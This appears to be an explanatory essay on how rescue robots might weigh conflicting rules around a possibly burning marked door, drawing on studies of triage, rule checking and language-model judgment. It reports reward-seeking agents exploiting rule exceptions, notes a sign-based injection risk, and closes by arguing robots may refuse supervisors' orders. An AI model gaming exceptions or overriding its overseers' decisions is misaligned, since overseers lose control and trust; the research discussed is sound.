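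Opening the door can still be worthwhile when the estimate is uncertain. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the average is still 0.3 and opening is still worth +0.24. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because every robot with the same software will repeat them. Even random errors do some harm, because the robot opens the doors it rates as safe, and these will include many where it has underestimated the fire. A designer could allow for this by having the robot open doors only when its estimate is below, for example, 0.2, but this would leave some people waiting. A supervisor may have information about the fire that the robot lacks, but asking takes time.

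### What people expect of a robot

Somebody has to choose w before the robot goes out. Hutler and colleagues regard the trade-offs that robots may make as a political question, which society should settle through democratic institutions. If they are right, public opinion matters, and two experiments give some idea of what it is.

Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, asked 199 people online about a train in a coal mine that has lost its brakes. It will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board unless someone switches it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner and slow down. Some participants read about a repairman at the switch, and others read about a repair robot. Each participant read what the repairman or robot did, judged whether it was morally wrong, and rated blame from 0 to 100. Switching the train was judged wrong by 36% and not switching it by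 16%. Blame averaged 41.6 for switching and 21.5 for doing nothing. The results did not differ significantly between the repairman and the robot.

An earlier experiment by Malle, Scheutz and others, from 2015, had found a large difference.

| 2015 experiment | Judged it morally wrong | Average blame (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human switches the train | 49% | 60 |
| Human does nothing | 15% | 12 |
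| Robot switches the train | 13% | 40 |
| Robot does nothing | 30% | 29 |

People were much more willing to accept the sacrifice from a robot. More of them faulted the robot for doing nothing than for acting, but they assigned it more blame when it acted.

In the 2015 story, the single miner's death was a side effect of saving the four, while in the later version, hitting that miner slowed the train. Scheutz and Malle think this difference may explain the change, but they point out that the earlier story was ambiguous and that the later one put more stress on saving lives. Participants were also more likely to think it wrong for the robot to switch the train when they judged the robot first (33%) than when they had just judged a human (24%).

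Deaths on the stairs would be a side effect of opening the door, so the 2015 story is the closer match. Responses to it suggest that the public might tolerate a lower w for robots than for firefighters. But the participants knew exactly who would die, and no sign forbade the robot to touch the switch. Most of them also didn't think the robot was wrong whichever choice it made, so their judgments are a poor basis for either requiring robots to open doors or forbidding it.

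### Triage

Medics at a disaster use triage rather than simply going where the most people are. They sort casualties by how urgently they need help and how likely they are to survive. Those who will die without quick treatment go first. People who can walk usually wait, and those who will probably die even with treatment may have to wait until more help arrives.

Immediate help might raise a bleeding person's chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.7, a gain of 0.5. For someone with a broken arm, it might raise the chance from 0.98 to 0.99, so helping five such people would gain only 0.05 in total. For someone with catastrophic injuries, it might raise the chance from 0.01 to 0.03, a gain of 0.02. A robot that tries to help as many people as possible would go to the five people with broken arms. A medic would go to the bleeding person, and so would a robot that tries to achieve the largest total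 gain in chances of survival.

Triage is therefore closer to maximising expected lives than it first appears, but medics sort people into a few broad classes using quick checks instead of estimating a probability for each person. This must sometimes put two people in the wrong order, but exhausted crews can do it fast and explain it afterwards. Triage also covers only people who have already been found, so it gives no rule for weighing a bleeding person in front of a robot against two people who are probably behind a door.

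Hutler and colleagues doubt that robots should make these choices. They wouldn't expect even a well-trained rescue dog to choose between the person more likely to survive the day and the person with more years to live, and in 2023 they doubted that robots had a better moral sense than dogs. AI has improved so much since then that the comparison may be out of date. But even a robot with excellent moral judgment would choose badly if it got the medical facts wrong.

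### How well robots assess casualties

The DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, tests how well robots can gather those facts. According to Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, the final simulated an open-air market just after a tornado hit, with 54 casualties. Some were in basements and collapsed buildings, some were slumped in cars, and others lay on the ground or wandered around asking for help. RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three Spot robot dogs.

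*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed figures for another team's performance in the first round. The team's robot had up to 30 minutes to find and assess people without touching them or getting human help. There were 20 casualties, a mix of volunteers and medical mannequins, spread over two scenarios. For each one, the robot had to report nine findings, such as severe bleeding, trouble breathing, head wounds and whether the person could speak.

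The robot first used a separate program for each sign, but these often produced no result because dust or an obstacle had blocked a sensor. The team then added a Bayesian network, a model that links the signs by probabilities so that evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. Three emergency specialists helped set those links. For example, the network used a 0.7 probability that a person with a head wound would have closed eyes.

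| Result for 20 casualties | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported correctly (of 180) | 25 | 96 |
| Findings reported wrongly | 30 | 75 |
| Findings not reported | 125 | 9 |
| Points in the open battlefield scenario | 25 of 132 | 61 of 132 |
| Points in the convoy ambush scenario | 16 of 108 | 45 of 108 |

The network raised the share of correct individual findings from 14% to 53%, which doesn't mean that the robot put 53% of the patients in the right order. It also more than doubled the number of wrong reports. The competition gave no points for either a wrong answer or a missing one, so a wrong guess didn't lower the score. In a real disaster, a wrong answer can be worse than a missing one, because a medic who reads "no severe bleeding" may walk past someone they would have checked if the robot had reported nothing.

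Severe bleeding is among the most urgent findings, and the robot with the network judged it correctly in 12 of 19 attempts. Coin flips would match or beat that result about 18% of the time. The robot got 16 of 19 correct when judging breathing, but only 7 when judging whether people could speak normally. The sample is small and comes from an early round, and the robots in the 2026 final may well be much better. The figures leave out a third scenario, a plane crash, because the team's hardware failed before it began.

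The robot is more likely to miss some people than others. It apparently never assessed one of the 20 casualties, who scored zero both with and without the network. Someone in a basement or under a blanket is harder to see than someone lying in a field. The network's rules may also mislead the robot in unusual cases. The specialists told the team that losing a leg almost always causes severe bleeding, so the robot might send help to a person who lost a leg years ago. It might take a deaf person's silence for a sign of injury. Someone bleeding internally, with no visible wound, might look well enough to wait.

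In the door case, the gain of 1.2 lives rests on judgments like these about two people the robot can't yet see. With the chance of fire at 0.3, opening the door is worthwhile only if the gain is at least about 0.86. The true gain could be lower than that just because the robot overestimated how badly the two people need help.

### When two people need help at once

Even with perfect information, a robot can fail because of how it turns the rule into movement. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, argues in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that it is easier to build a robot that weighs consequences than one that follows duties, because a simulator can estimate consequences. (A single prohibition such as "do not open doors" is easier still, but it is hardly a whole ethics of duty.)

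Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built such a robot and tested it in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. They used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, and a square "hole" that existed only in software. Robot A had the hole's location. Robot H, which stood in for a human, did not have it and drove straight towards the hole.

Every half-second, a simulator on a linked laptop could test about 30 possible moves for A and predict what would happen to both robots over the next ten seconds. The paper explains the scoring with a simpler example, in which A has four moves and danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

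| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right (slow collision) | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If all the moves leave the human equally safe, A chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the move least dangerous for the human, even at some risk to itself. Here A goes right and bumps into the human before the human reaches the hole.

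On its own, A always avoided the hole. When H was there too, A rescued it in every run by driving into its path, which made H swerve away. The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, and started H and H2 at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, A saved one of them in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14 (Winfield, *Experiments designing an ethical robot*, Robohub, 2014), so it saved at least one about 58% of the time.

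A often failed because it dithered, as Winfield puts it. It set off towards one robot, detected that the other was also in danger, and turned towards that one instead. The simulator ran every half-second with no memory of its last choice, so nothing kept A heading for the first robot. When A did save a robot, it was often because that robot had started slightly earlier or closer, and A reached it before detecting that the other was in danger.

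In total, A saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins. It would probably have saved at least 33 if it had picked one at the start of each run and stuck with it. It never failed when there was only one to save, and Winfield writes that there was clearly time to rescue one.

Winfield and colleagues could have programmed a way to choose between H and H2, but deliberately didn't because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That makes sense in an experiment about dilemmas, but people would die if a rescue robot had no such rule. The ethical question isn't hard, because with one person on each side, either choice saves the same number of people, and nearly everyone should accept Taurek's coin toss. Going to the nearer person would also work, as long as the robot then sticks with that choice. A sensible design would let it change course only if the expected gain outweighs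 the time lost by turning round.

The experiment was much simpler than a rescue. An external tracking system gave A everyone's exact position, and the stand-ins moved predictably. In a follow-up, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), a humanoid robot kept another humanoid out of danger in four experiments, but it had only one stand-in to protect and so never had to choose between two.

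## How a conflict between rules can be defined and settled

The small wheeled robot that dithered between two people had only one rule to follow. The robot in the door case has a rescue rule and a restriction, and it may be unable to obey both however steadily it drives. A rule conflict is a situation in which no available action satisfies every rule that applies. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give a formal definition for two rules, which they take from the philosopher Lou Goble:

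Conflict(φ, ψ) ↔ Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

Two obligations conflict when the robot cannot fulfil both. In symbols, this is Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ), where φ and ψ are two things the robot might do, O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is possible that". The definition also covers restrictions, because a ban on opening a door is an obligation to keep it shut.

Some conflicts appear only among three or more rules. Suppose a robot with two oxygen bottles has a duty to give one to each of three people. It can help any two of them, so no pair of duties conflicts, but it can't carry out all three.

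A conflict between rules can make software that reasons by logic derive unrelated duties. If the robot must bring the two people out and must keep the door shut, the usual rules of inference let it conclude that it must do both at once. That is impossible, and in ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility, so the robot could derive any duty at all, such as a duty to drive down the stairs. Logicians call this normative explosion. A robot therefore needs a way to keep a conflict from affecting the rest of its reasoning, as well as a way to choose what to do.

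What counts as "possible" in the definition depends on what the robot can do. If the robot has a loudspeaker and the room has a safe window, it might guide the two people out through the window without touching the door, and the rules would not conflict. Designers can therefore reduce conflicts by giving a robot more ways to help.

### Situations that only look like conflicts

Two rules don't conflict when one of them doesn't apply. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) gives the example of a shop worker who must go to work every weekday but may take a day off after requesting it in advance. On that day, the permission suspends the duty to work. Similarly, a robot's duty to stay out of taped-off zones is suspended when its commander assigns it to search inside one.

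A badly written rule can also look like a conflict between good rules. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that they had programmed to follow the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. One of its conditions forbids using something bad as the means to something good. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When they simulated a fire at night, the system ruled out evacuation because people needed light to find their way out, which made something slightly bad the means to something very good.

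Nobody involved believed that electricity mattered more than lives. Dennis and Fisher think the example looked simple enough that many people would have approved it without spotting the problem. Even the developers couldn't agree at first on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, rather than a means to anything. A robot can't be expected to find such a mistake during a rescue, so the people who write its rules have to find it beforehand.

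The conflict at the door arises largely because the robot does not know whether there is a fire behind it. If there is a fire, the rescue rule and the sign both require the robot to leave the door shut. If there is no fire, whether the rules conflict depends on how the sign is read. The restriction could hold until a person with authority takes the sign down, going by its wording, or it could have ended with the danger, going by its purpose. On the reading by purpose, a robot that knew all the facts would never face a conflict at this door.

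More information would not remove every conflict. Suppose the robot knows that there is a fire and that opening the door will save five people in the room but let out smoke that will kill two people on the stairs. A rule against causing deaths then forbids what the rescue rule requires. It makes sense for a robot to check the door's temperature before treating the problem as a moral one, but its designers still have to decide what it should do if the conflict remains.

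### Vetoes and mission plans

The simplest way to settle a conflict between rules is to always give one kind of rule priority. These rules are hard limits, which the robot's own reasoning can never override. The roboticist Ronald Arkin built a well-known design, the ethical governor, around such limits for armed military drones. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out.

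The governor first compares the proposed attack with every prohibition in force. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it and reports the reason, so that the drone or its operator can make a new plan. If the attack would break none, the governor still blocks it unless the mission's rules require the attack. Finally, the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least collateral damage. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor stopped the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property.

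A veto suits an armed drone better than a rescue robot, because a drone that holds its fire usually leaves things as they were, and someone can still order the attack later, while keeping the door shut leaves two people in a damaged building. The veto keeps the door shut whether the chance of fire is 0.3 or 0.01. On average, this saves 0.24 fewer lives per door than opening it would when the chance is 0.3, and about 1.17 fewer when it is 0.01. However, the veto also stops a robot that badly underestimates the chance of fire from opening the door.

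Designers also have to keep hard limits from conflicting. A robot that may never open a marked door and may never leave a living person behind has no permitted action if someone is alive on the other side of one. The limits must always allow at least one action, such as stopping in place.

*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a mission as a flowchart of goals, each of which can end in success, failure or "constraint". A goal ends in constraint when the robot recognises that it is about to break a rule, and the flowchart then gives it something else to do. For a robot searching a floor, success might lead to the next floor, and failure, such as a broken track, might lead to a call for recovery. A marked door would end the goal in constraint, after which the robot could report the door and search the remaining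 rooms. The plan can also require the robot to consult a human commander at that point.

Before the mission starts, software can check that the robot can carry out each goal and recognise each constraint, and that no route through the flowchart breaks a rule. This guarantee depends on the robot detecting a violation before it happens. That is easy for the rule "do not open this door" but much harder for "do not let smoke reach the stairs", because the robot may not be able to detect the smoke until it has opened the door. Brutzman and colleagues also assume that the mission plan has already settled any conflicts between ethical priorities. Their method can send the decision about the door to the right person, who must then make it.

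### Ranking the rules

A fixed ranking of rules lets a robot choose between two options that each break a rule. In earlier work that Dennis and Fisher describe, an uncrewed aircraft must make an emergency landing. Harming people ranks as the most serious wrong, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging property. The aircraft compares the available sites and chooses the one where landing would break the fewest and least serious rules. Landing in an empty field breaks none. Landing on an empty public road or in a field with power lines risks damaging property, and landing in a field with people in it risks harming them.

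The researchers tested the aircraft's choices by model checking, in which software works through every situation that a model allows. They tried every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft landed on the road only if it had no empty field. Such a check can show that the robot follows its ranking, but not whether the ranking is good. Test scenarios with an obvious right answer can expose a bad ranking.

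The aircraft's choice is easy because its options break different rules. In the door case, people may die whichever option the robot chooses. If its highest rule is to prevent harm to people, both options risk breaking that rule. If its highest rule covers only harm that the robot causes, it keeps the door shut if there is any chance of fire. If rescue comes first, the robot opens every marked door if it expects to save more people than it endangers, regardless of the sign.

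A plain ranking also doesn't account for probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a higher rule outweighs the certainty of breaking a lower one, unless designers set a threshold below which risks don't count. A robot moving among injured people always has some chance of hurting one of them, so without a threshold it could hardly move.

Ranking the reasons for restrictions works better than ranking the restrictions themselves. Suppose designers ranked danger to other people first, then rescue, then danger to the robot, then property. The robot would leave a door shut if there was a fire behind it, cross a weak floor if doing so endangered nobody else, and ignore a sign meant only to protect furniture. But the robot would have to know why someone put up the sign, and in the door case it doesn't.

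Lawyers have ways to rank rules without knowing the reasons behind them. Joyce discusses *lex superior*, under which the rule from the higher authority wins, and *lex posterior*, under which the newer rule wins. The sign in the door case has no name or date, so neither principle can settle the conflict. Even with a date, *lex posterior* could be dangerous. If a fire crew marked the door at noon and the robot received its instructions at 12:05, the newer instruction to save people would override the warning, even though the person who gave that instruction may not have known about the door.

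### When the specific rule wins

Another legal principle, *lex specialis*, gives priority to the more specific rule. Joyce illustrates it with an example from the philosopher John Horty: you shouldn't eat with your fingers, but if someone serves you asparagus, you should. The asparagus rule takes priority because it makes sense only as an exception to the general rule.

*Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues, 2022) turns this principle into an algorithm for combining if-then rules from several people. In its example, a police robot in a supermarket finds a child smoking where smoking is forbidden. One person wants the robot to call the police about any illegal activity. Another wants it to alert the parents if the offender is a child, and they agree that it shouldn't do both. The algorithm keeps the rule about children and narrows the general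 rule, so the robot calls the police only about adults.

Ozaki and colleagues call the original pair of rules incoherent, and reserve the word "conflict" for cases that an extra condition can't resolve. The rules would conflict if one person wanted the police called about any illegal activity and the other wanted the parents called about any illegal activity. Neither rule is more specific, so the algorithm has no condition it can add to reconcile them. If the rules contain no such conflicts, no repetition and no circular chains, the algorithm always finds a compromise, and does so quickly. If any of these requirements isn't met, there may be no compromise.

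In the door case, the sign always takes precedence under *lex specialis*, because "do not enter" applies to one door while "save as many people as possible" applies everywhere. The robot would keep the door shut whether two people or two hundred were behind it, and whether the chance of fire was high or almost zero. Nearly every restriction is more specific than a general rescue rule, so a robot that follows this principle treats nearly all of them as hard limits, even if its designers never meant it to.

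Designers could respond with a more specific rescue rule, such as "if someone calls for help behind a door, open it". But neither this rule nor "if a door is marked, keep it shut" is more specific than the other, because some marked doors have nobody calling behind them and some people call from behind unmarked doors. The incoherence test in *Finding Common Ground* would not flag this pair, because it covers only cases where one rule's condition implies the other's. The conflict would appear when the robot detected a call for help behind a marked door.

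### Putting numbers on rules

Kasenberg and Scheutz give each rule a weight and let the robot suspend rules at a price. At every step, the robot either keeps or suspends each rule, and it looks for the plan with the lowest expected violation cost:

Violation cost = Σ γᵗ × Wₜ, summed over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Wₜ is the total weight of the rules that the robot suspends at step t. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count a little less than earlier ones. Without γ, a violation that went on forever would add up to an infinite total, and the robot couldn't compare two such violations.

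The method was tested on a simulated vacuum cleaner with γ set to 0.99. The weights were 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to the vacuum cleaner, and 40,000 for preventing injury to people.

| Situation | Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that could damage the robot will dry in three steps | Wait | 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 |
| | Vacuum it up | 200 |
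| Broken glass, and no way to warn the person next door | Leave it for even one step | 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 |
| | Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Broken glass, and the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | Interrupt the call, then leave the glass forever | 3.96 + 100 = 103.96 |
| | Vacuum it up | 200 |

The 0.125 is the chance, at each step, that the person walks into the room. The 3.96 is the penalty for interrupting, reduced because the call may end before the robot arrives. In each situation, the robot chose the option with the lower penalty. It waited for the puddle to dry. It damaged itself to remove the glass, but when it could give a warning, it gave one and left the glass on the floor permanently.

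That last choice depends on γ, which sets how much future wrongs count. If γ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200 instead of 100. With the interruption, the total would be about 204, and the robot would clean up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

For the door case, let each expected death carry a penalty of 1 and opening a marked door a penalty of d. (d is different from the earlier weight w, which applied to deaths the robot causes.) Opening the door carries a total penalty of d + 0.3 × 2, or d + 0.60. Leaving it shut carries a penalty of 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 for the expected lives the robot could have saved. The robot therefore opens the door if d is less than 0.24, that is, if obeying the sign is worth less than about a quarter of a life.

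The weight d should cover only what the 0.60 estimate leaves out. For example, crews may stop relying on marked doors to stay shut once robots start opening them, and people elsewhere could die as a result. Designers could easily set d too high by raising it because marked doors often have fires behind them. The estimate already includes the fire, so this would count it twice.

Unlike a veto or a ranking, this method accounts for how likely and how serious each outcome is. It also keeps the rules separate, so a supervisor could find out which one the robot suspended. But it assumes that the robot knows the probability of every outcome, and in the door case the 0.3 is an estimate. The computation also grows very fast with the number of rules. With four rules, there are 16 combinations of keeping and suspending at each step, and with 20 rules, more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested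 their method in two simulated rooms, which are a much smaller problem than a collapsed building.

### Writing the exceptions in advance

People can also settle conflicts before the robot goes out, by writing exceptions into its rules. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, describe a care robot whose user refuses medicine. Respecting the user's choice conflicts with preventing harm, and what the robot should do depends partly on how critical the medicine is. In their approach, people make that moral choice and the robot only carries it out. Townsend and colleagues ask the people choosing to imagine that they don't know whose position they will be in, much as Taurek's passengers agree on a rescue policy before anyone knows who will need saving.

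The resulting rules need a form that both lawyers and computers can read. SLEEC is a language for this purpose, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that it can express. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, explain it with the rules of another care robot, which helps a user with mild impairments to cook and calls for help in an emergency. One rule reads:

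`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

"When" introduces the event that triggers the rule, and an optional condition can follow it. "Then" introduces what the robot must or must not do, and "within" sets a time limit. "Unless" introduces an exception, which can have its own response. If an exception has no response, the rule doesn't apply in that case. Names that start with a capital letter stand for events, and names that start with a small letter stand for facts the robot can look up. A rule can have several exceptions, and if more than one is true, the outermost takes priority.

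Two of the care robot's rules seem sensible separately but can conflict. After a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the user doesn't agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes. (The paper's explanation gives this ban as three minutes, but the problem is the same.) Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must then call by the third minute but must not call before the fourth.

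SLEEC-TK, a set of software tools, translates the rules into a mathematical model and compares them in pairs to check for conflicts and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. Another program, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines the whole rule set at once. Its users list what must never happen and what the robot must be able to do. The program then checks for gaps, where the rules fail to prevent something on the first list, and for over-restrictive rules, which block something on the second.

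LEGOS-SLEEC found another fault in the rule about falls. The rule forbids the robot to call for help without the user's agreement, which an unconscious person can't give, so the robot couldn't call when its user needed help most. Calinescu and colleagues repaired the rule by applying the ban only if the user is responsive. The robot then has to check for responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting any reply. Repairing a rule can therefore require better equipment, and Calinescu and colleagues think the team should be ready to cancel the robot if that equipment can't be provided.

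Cutting the ban to one minute removed the conflict with the smoke alarm, because the robot always has two minutes to call after an alarm, which is longer than the ban. But a conscious person's refusal now binds the robot for only a minute, even if there is no smoke. An exception for smoke alarms would have protected the refusal better. The checker can show that two rules conflict, but people have to judge what would be lost with each possible repair.

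### A rule set for the door

The same method can be tried on a small, invented set of rescue rules. They apply to one door at a time.

| Rule | First draft | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | `when PersonBehindDoor then OpenDoor within 2 minutes` | `when PersonBehindDoor then OpenDoor within 2 minutes unless (doorMarked or doorHot) then AskSupervisor within 1 minutes` |
| D2 | `when MarkedDoorFound then not OpenDoor within 10 minutes unless supervisorApproves` | `when MarkedDoorFound then not OpenDoor within 10 minutes unless (supervisorApproves or ((not radioWorks) and (not doorHot)))` |
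| D3 | `when DoorOpened then CloseDoor within 1 minutes unless personInDoorway` | No change |

The first drafts of D1 and D2 conflict. If the robot finds the marked door and detects a person behind it a minute later, D1 requires it to open the door by the third minute. D2 forbids this without the supervisor's approval, and the supervisor takes four minutes to answer. The revised D1 requires the robot to ask about a marked door instead of opening it.

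The first draft also has a gap. If "the robot opens a hot door without asking" is on the list of things that must never happen, the draft doesn't prevent it, because D1 requires the robot to open an unmarked door even if there is a fire behind it. The draft covers doors with a sign but overlooks fires behind unmarked doors, and the repaired D1 covers both.

The first draft of D2 is over-restrictive if the robot is meant to rescue people without a radio signal. The robot can't receive approval without a signal, so it can never open the door in time. Requiring an unconscious person's consent is the same mistake. The repaired D2 lifts the ban if the radio is dead and the door is cool. It allows the robot to open the door but doesn't require it to. A fire service might well refuse to allow even this, since a cool door doesn't rule out a fire further inside.

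One weakness of the rules is that they treat a door as either hot or not, when the robot has only an estimate. Someone has to choose the temperature or probability at which `doorHot` becomes true. Much of the moral decision is made in choosing that threshold, and this is not visible in the rules. The exceptions also cover only situations that people have thought of. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They regard deciding when a set of exceptions is good enough as an open problem.

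A robot with correct rules can still behave incorrectly, so the researchers also check its design. In one example, they supposed that engineers had designed the care robot to finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker produced a timeline in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the call for help came after the four-minute limit. A rescue robot that finished mapping a corridor before it reported a voice could fail in the same way.

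### Robots that look for loopholes

Every exception to a rule gives the robot a possible way around it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses the term "norm avoidance" for formally obeying a rule while defeating its purpose, for example by deliberately bringing about an exception. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people apparently did this by adopting dogs, because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

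The problem arises easily in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One version of the video game *Pac-Man* forbids the player to eat ghosts, except in self-defence when the player is next to an orange one. Eating ghosts also earns points, so a program can raise its score by moving next to orange ghosts. In another of Alcaraz's examples, a driverless tram may break the speed limit only if it is late. It waits at a stop to collect more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds.

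The repaired D2 has a loophole of this kind. A robot trained to rescue people quickly could learn to drive behind a thick concrete wall, lose its radio signal, and open the door without asking. It could learn this simply because training runs with a lost signal tended to end in faster rescues, even if nobody programmed the behavior and the robot had no concept of cheating.

Alcaraz proposes that the robot track whether it caused the exception. It counts as having caused the exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. In strict order of priority, the robot avoids outright violations, avoids using exceptions it caused, and pursues reward. More elaborate versions also make it prefer a route to its goal that needs no exception, and let it use an exception it caused if it did so while properly pursuing a different goal.

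He compared these versions in six small test cases.

| Method | Cases with the desired behaviour (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Maximise reward | 1 |
| Avoid exceptions that the robot caused | 4 |
| Also prefer routes that need no exception | 5 |
| Also allow for a different, legitimate goal | 6 |

The last version matters for rescue because a robot often has to enter places without a signal to look for people who may be trapped there. Treating every lost signal as a trick would be a mistake. But a robot that always has someone to search for nearly always has a legitimate reason to go where the signal is poor. The test cases don't show how to tell a trick from a legitimate search in a real building, since each was a simple diagram with a few possible moves and no randomness. Alcaraz also leaves open the case where two robots create exceptions for each other.

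### Leaving the decision to a language model

Instead of assigning weights or writing exceptions, designers could describe the situation to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and let it judge between the rules. The model can handle a sign that nobody anticipated and produce an explanation of its choice in words. Many robots already use vision-language models, which also take in images, to plan their actions.

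*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten such models on 8,707 household scenes, each with a generated picture and several possible actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot can clean the floor so that nobody slips, or try to comfort her. Neither choice is simply correct, so the researchers first recorded what each model chose by default. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and rarely put privacy first.

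The researchers then told the models which value to put first.

| Instruction | Share of choices that followed it | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Matches what the model would have chosen anyway | 65.3–79.7% | about 35% |
| Conflicts with what the model would have chosen | 13.4–24.6% | about 20% |

When the instruction conflicted with the default, six of the ten models did worse than random choice. A model that ignored the instruction would have scored close to zero, so the instruction had a small effect. Misunderstanding explains only part of the failure. Even when a model could correctly name the value behind an action, it followed the conflicting instruction in only 15.9% to 29.3% of cases.

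A fire service might tell its robots to give more weight to privacy when deciding whether to enter homes in a street of lightly damaged houses. Based on these results, a robot running one of the tested models would often act as it would have without the instruction.

After Han and colleagues trained one of the smaller models on part of their data, it followed conflicting instructions in 77.8% of new scenes, up from 18.0%. But those scenes came from the same collection, and the model's accuracy on a different test of values rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%. Most of the ten models were small enough to run on modest hardware. The best models of late 2026 are far larger and may follow such instructions much better, but a robot without a radio signal can use only a model that runs on its own hardware.

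*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. A language model recalled decisions that robots and AI systems face in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and turned them into questions. In one, the computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey* must decide whether to let a crew member back into the spacecraft. People voted on which answers were acceptable. Google's Gemini model agreed with them 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when its instructions included a "constitution", a written list of principles. With a prompt designed to make the model misbehave, the constitution raised agreement from 23.3% to 92.3%.

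That remaining 7.7% is a concern for a robot that reads signs, because anyone can write "supervisor has approved entry" on a door, and this might mislead the robot.

The two studies don't contradict each other. The constitution in Sermanet and colleagues' study pushed the model towards what nearly everyone wants, while the instructions in *RobotValues* pushed models away from their own preferences. Neither study tested a rescue. Sermanet and colleagues scored the model on 264 answers to 51 questions, and only where the voters agreed. This left out conflicts that divide people, and the door case may well be one of them.

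A language model may be more useful for supplying facts to written rules than for replacing them. It could read the sign, judge whether a sound behind the door is a voice, and work out whether a fire crew or a tenant wrote the warning. Rules people have already checked would then determine how the robot acts on those answers. If the model mistook a fire crew's warning for a tenant's, the robot could still open the wrong door. But investigators could trace the error to that judgment and correct it in every robot that uses the same software.

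## When a robot may depart from its orders

Even carefully checked rules can't guarantee that every order a robot receives is a good one. A supervisor may tell it to open a door that has become hot since anyone last checked. A sign may be out of date. Or the robot may detect a voice in a side room while on its way to someone else.

The robot might do better by departing from its orders in each of these situations, but it would depart in a different way each time. If it leaves the hot door shut, it refuses an order. If it opens the marked door, it breaks a restriction still in force. If it turns towards the voice, it leaves an assigned task to help someone else. People often treat these acts as the same when they discuss disobedient machines, although an argument that justifies one may not justify another.

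Researchers use several overlapping terms for machines that depart from their orders. A "rebel agent" may refuse a goal or plan that conflicts with its own motivation. "Intelligent disobedience" describes a guide dog refusing a dangerous command from its owner. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) give the example of a guide robot whose blind owner says "go" at a green light while a driver is running the red. They prefer the narrower term "non-compliance", which covers refusing an explicit command for any reason.

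Earlier work on rejecting commands gave robots a procedure for evaluating an order and explaining a refusal. Reuth Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) extends the evaluation to the plan the order serves. Opening a door might be harmless in itself but ruin a plan to bring people down the stairs, if it would let smoke fill the stairwell. Mirsky also thinks the form of disobedience should fit the robot's level of autonomy. A remotely driven robot might only display a warning, while one that plans its own route could propose another way in.

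### Refusing an order

A robot may have reason to refuse an order to open a door if doing so could let smoke into the stairs. The robot is at the door and the supervisor usually isn't, so the robot may have newer information. Refusing is also easier to reverse than obeying, because someone can still open the door later. Once smoke has reached the stairs, closing the door won't remove it.

Suppose the supervisor in the door case orders the robot to open the door. The robot finds the door warm and raises its estimated chance of fire from 0.3 to 0.5. On that estimate, opening the door loses 0.40 lives on average, so the robot has good reason to refuse. But the supervisor may have just heard from a crew that put the fire out. Opening the door would then gain 1.2 lives, and a robot that flatly refused would miss that gain.

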